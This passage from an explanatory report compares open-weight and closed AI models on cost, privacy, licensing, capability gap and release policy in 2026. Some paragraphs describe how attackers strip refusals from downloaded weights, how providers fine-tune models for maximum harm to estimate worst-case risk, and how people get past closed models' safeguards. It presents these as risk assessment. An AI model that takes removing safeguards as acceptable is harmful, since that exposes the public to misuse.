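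A smaller model has a much lower break-even point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which costs about $2,200 a month at the same assumed rent, before staff. At that cost, the company breaks even against GPT-6.1 Sol at 550 million tokens a month. However, gpt-oss-120b is a much weaker model, and a company that finds it good enough could also buy access to it from a hosting provider for far less than $4 per million tokens.

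### Privacy, continuity and control

Open weights keep a hospital's records from the provider only if the hospital hosts the model itself. Anyone who uses Kimi through Moonshot's API sends their prompts to Moonshot, which Anthropic has accused of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude. A developer who rents Kimi from another hosting company has to trust that company instead.

Holding the weights also protects developers when a provider retires a model. TrustList reports that Moonshot plans to retire its hosted K2 models by the end of December 2026. Developers who depend on that service will have to switch, while anyone with a copy of the K2 weights can keep running the same version or find a host that will. But that version won't improve, and they still need hardware to run it on. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo may be hard to run elsewhere because Amazon optimised it for its own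 chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying it was unclear how easily companies could run it themselves at first.

A developer who has the weights can retrain the model in any way, including ways a provider's fine-tuning service doesn't offer, and keep the result. Other providers benefit too. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model, in the last phase of training Inkling.

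Developers who gain this control also take over the safety work. An API provider runs classifiers, watches for misuse across accounts and repairs its safeguards when somebody breaks them. A company that downloads a model gets only the refusals trained into it. OpenAI warned in its documentation for gpt-oss that some developers would need to add protections to match those around its hosted models. It later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that judges text against a policy the developer writes, so a small company doesn't have to start from scratch. But if the Spanish app runs on downloaded weights and a learner uses it to write threats, nobody will notice unless the company monitors the app for misuse.

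### What the licences allow

Anyone who downloads a model is able to alter it, but its licence may forbid some uses or exclude some companies. The table runs from the most permissive terms to the most restrictive.

| Licence | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 | Keep the legal notices |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
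| Llama 4 licence | Llama 4 | Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users at its release need Meta's permission; companies based in the EU get no rights to models that handle images |
| Tencent Hunyuan licence | Hunyuan-A13B | No use in the EU, the UK or South Korea |

Meta's 700-million-user limit affects only a handful of rivals, but the European clause excludes developers of any size, from a two-person start-up in Lyon to a large bank. The start-up's customers may still use a product built on Llama 4 by a developer elsewhere.

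Providers can enforce these licence terms against companies that have lawyers, assets and a reputation. A bank will probably read the licence before it deploys the model, and Meta could sue a large competitor that ignored it. The terms accomplish little against people who hide what they are doing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence banned military use. Meta had no way to see such use or cut off access. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a person. If it doesn't, a provider may have a claim only against people who accepted its licence as a contract.

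### OpenAI returns to open weights and Meta retreats

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had delayed the release, citing safety, and used part of that time to find out what an attacker could do with the weights.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. This was a better test than checking whether the published version refused dangerous requests,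 because an attacker would remove the refusals first.

Meta moved the other way. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in July 2024 that open models were good for Meta because its business, unlike its competitors', did not depend on selling access to models. A year later, after Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In July 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* described Meta as a former advocate of open models that had stepped back. Amazon's December comparison includes an open-weight model called Muse Spark Open, and Meta uses the Muse name, so Meta seems to be publishing some weights again. Outside developers who built businesses on Llama can keep the old models but were not promised new ones.

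### How far behind are the best open models?

Chinese companies released most of the leading open-weight models of 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out around the time of the June restrictions, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in the autumn. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on a widely used index.

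For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay has varied without clearly shrinking. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3.

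Other estimates put the Chinese models further behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's estimate of four months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and action against distillation take effect. None of these estimates includes models that American companies have not released.

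Results also vary widely between kinds of work, which a single number doesn't show. These scores come from a comparison by Amazon, which ran most of the tests itself but took the second row from an independent leaderboard.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Office automation (AutomationBench-AA) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
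| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 |
| Very long tasks (Amazon's internal test) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

A developer gives up little or nothing by choosing Kimi for everyday coding or office work, but Fable 5.2 is much better for a research agent that must work alone for a long time. Moonshot's own results show a similar pattern. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Opus 5.5, and Amazon got 63.3% when it ran the test. But on a set of very hard questions answered without tools, Kimi scored 39.4 against 65.8 for a closed rival, according to the Korean forum summary *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026).

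### Should providers hold back the strongest weights?

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argue for restraint. They accept that openness has brought large benefits and that publishing most models is reasonable. But they argue that a provider should not publish a future model that could help someone cause extreme harm, because a release cannot be taken back and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. They add that a provider can pursue many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers deep access to a hosted model and giving the public some say over how the company runs it.

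Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied to this kind of argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A study that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen shows little about the risk the model adds if a search engine gives the same explanation. They checked whether studies of misuse had identified a specific threat, described existing risks and defences, shown what open models added, considered how hard the new risk would be to defend against, and stated their assumptions. Many studies had skipped some of these steps, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research was too incomplete to establish how much risk open models add. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, summarises the paper as showing that the added risk was very small. That is a stronger claim, because without good measurements the risk could be large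 or small.

The two papers disagree less than their supporters do. Seger and colleagues worried mostly about future models, while Kapoor and colleagues assessed the evidence about existing ones. By 2026, both sides had more evidence. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a language model could find and exploit serious software flaws on a large scale, and open models were months behind closed ones. Providers can therefore no longer treat dangerous models as a distant possibility.

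Measurement has also improved. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested Inkling before releasing the weights in July 2026. Four outside organisations looked for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The company also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. These versions did no better than open-weight models already available to download. This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues asked for, and it is good evidence that releasing Inkling added little risk. It is much weaker evidence about releasing a frontier model, as Thinking Machines acknowledges.

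Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models has a weakness, though, because published weights stay in the baseline permanently. The provider with the lowest standards therefore determines what everyone else can call a small increase in risk. Özcan and colleagues give an early example from 2025, when Anthropic restricted Opus 4 because of possible biological and other risks while DeepSeek openly released an updated R1 with higher general scores. General scores don't measure biological danger, so the example doesn't prove that Anthropic's caution was useless, but it shows that one company's restraint may achieve little.

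Providers have also tried to make the weights less dangerous. Thinking Machines suggests that much harmful biological ability depends on particular facts, such as laboratory protocols, which a provider could remove from the training data. It cites research in which filtering lowered scores on dangerous tasks and left other abilities intact. Moonshot similarly removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's later training before releasing the weights. According to the Korean summary, the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. That reduction is small, given that the model also lost some useful ability, probably because finding flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which a provider can't remove from a coding model. Filtering may therefore work better for biology than for hacking.

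Supporters of open weights point out that the harms on record mostly involve closed models. Florian Brand's essay *The Myth of unsafe Open Source AI*, which Lambert lists, argues that people regularly get past closed models' safeguards and cause real damage, while the dangers specific to open weights remain hypothetical. Many such cases are on record, but most come from API providers' own logs, and nobody has equivalent logs for models that criminals run on their own computers. The lack of reported misuse is therefore weak evidence that downloaded models are safer, though a catastrophe would presumably have come to light.

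The case for withholding weights therefore depends on the model. Withholding another model like Inkling would deprive outside developers of a useful tool and protect almost nobody. But delaying the first open-weight model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability by a few months could give defenders time to fix security flaws before every attacker had a copy.

### Did the June restrictions increase demand?

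After the government's intervention, several founders said they were taking open models more seriously. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, told Hürriyet Daily News that losing Fable 5 was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, said that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable and that large companies no longer buy from a single provider. Both felt the disruption, but they were stating intentions, and neither said how much work they had moved to other models.

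On the router OpenRouter, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of usage fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, and DeepSeek took a clear lead. Almost all of that period came before the directive of 12 June, so the restrictions can't explain most of the fall. Price was probably a bigger factor, because closed models were getting more expensive to use while free ones improved.

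OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch, while many large companies buy directly from a provider or through a cloud company. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer sales. Anthropic's revenue grew many times over between 2025 and 2026.

Companies that sell open models have since described strong interest in them. Amazon says customers told it that open weights give them control of their AI, and resellers quoted in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) expect these models to help with costs. Both Amazon and the resellers have a commercial interest in promoting the models. Showing that the June orders had an effect would require comparing usage in the weeks before and after them, preferably separately for foreign and American customers, since the directive gave foreign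 customers more reason to switch.

Switching to open models may not protect developers from governments forever. Lambert warned in July that vague federal oversight could lead to a ban on the strongest open models. A ban could stop the next release and leave developers with models that slowly fall behind. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects China would also want to keep Mythos-level models closed. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right points.

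### Between an API and a download

Some providers now open a model through an API first and release the weights later. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a limited group, then opening a monitored API to everyone, offering fine-tuning on its own machines, and publishing the weights only if the evidence from each step supports it. This approach gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, and lets the company see how people misuse the model while it can still cut off their access.

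Thinking Machines followed a short version of this plan with its next model. On 5 November, it offered the model through its fine-tuning service, Tinker, and said it intended to release the weights the following week, after outside safety tests (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). By 1 December, Amazon listed the model as open-weight. Moonshot also delayed a release, publishing K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launching the model on its API, but it did not present the wait as a safety test.

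Outside testers can try an agreed set of attacks in a week or two, but that is too short a time to learn much from real misuse, which took OpenAI months to discover with GPT-3. A provider that announces the release date in advance will also feel pressure to meet it whatever the tests find. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step or stop the process.

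Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose vetted downloads for models that are too dangerous to publish but valuable to science. Only approved researchers would get the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet people who want to study their records. The centre's *Can open weight models ever be safe* likewise suggests that some future weights might be open only to verified users. The researchers could study and alter the model freely, but any of them could leak it, as happened with LLaMA. The plan suits a few well-secured laboratories better than thousands of start-ups.

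Outside developers can also work on the weights without downloading them, in a hosted environment such as Tinker, where the company can monitor customers and withdraw access. Özcan and colleagues suggest similar closed environments for academic research. For a developer who mainly wants a customised model, this offers most of what a download would, without the cost of the machines. It does little for a hospital that can't let records leave the building, or for a foreign tax office that fears another letter from Washington could cut off its access.
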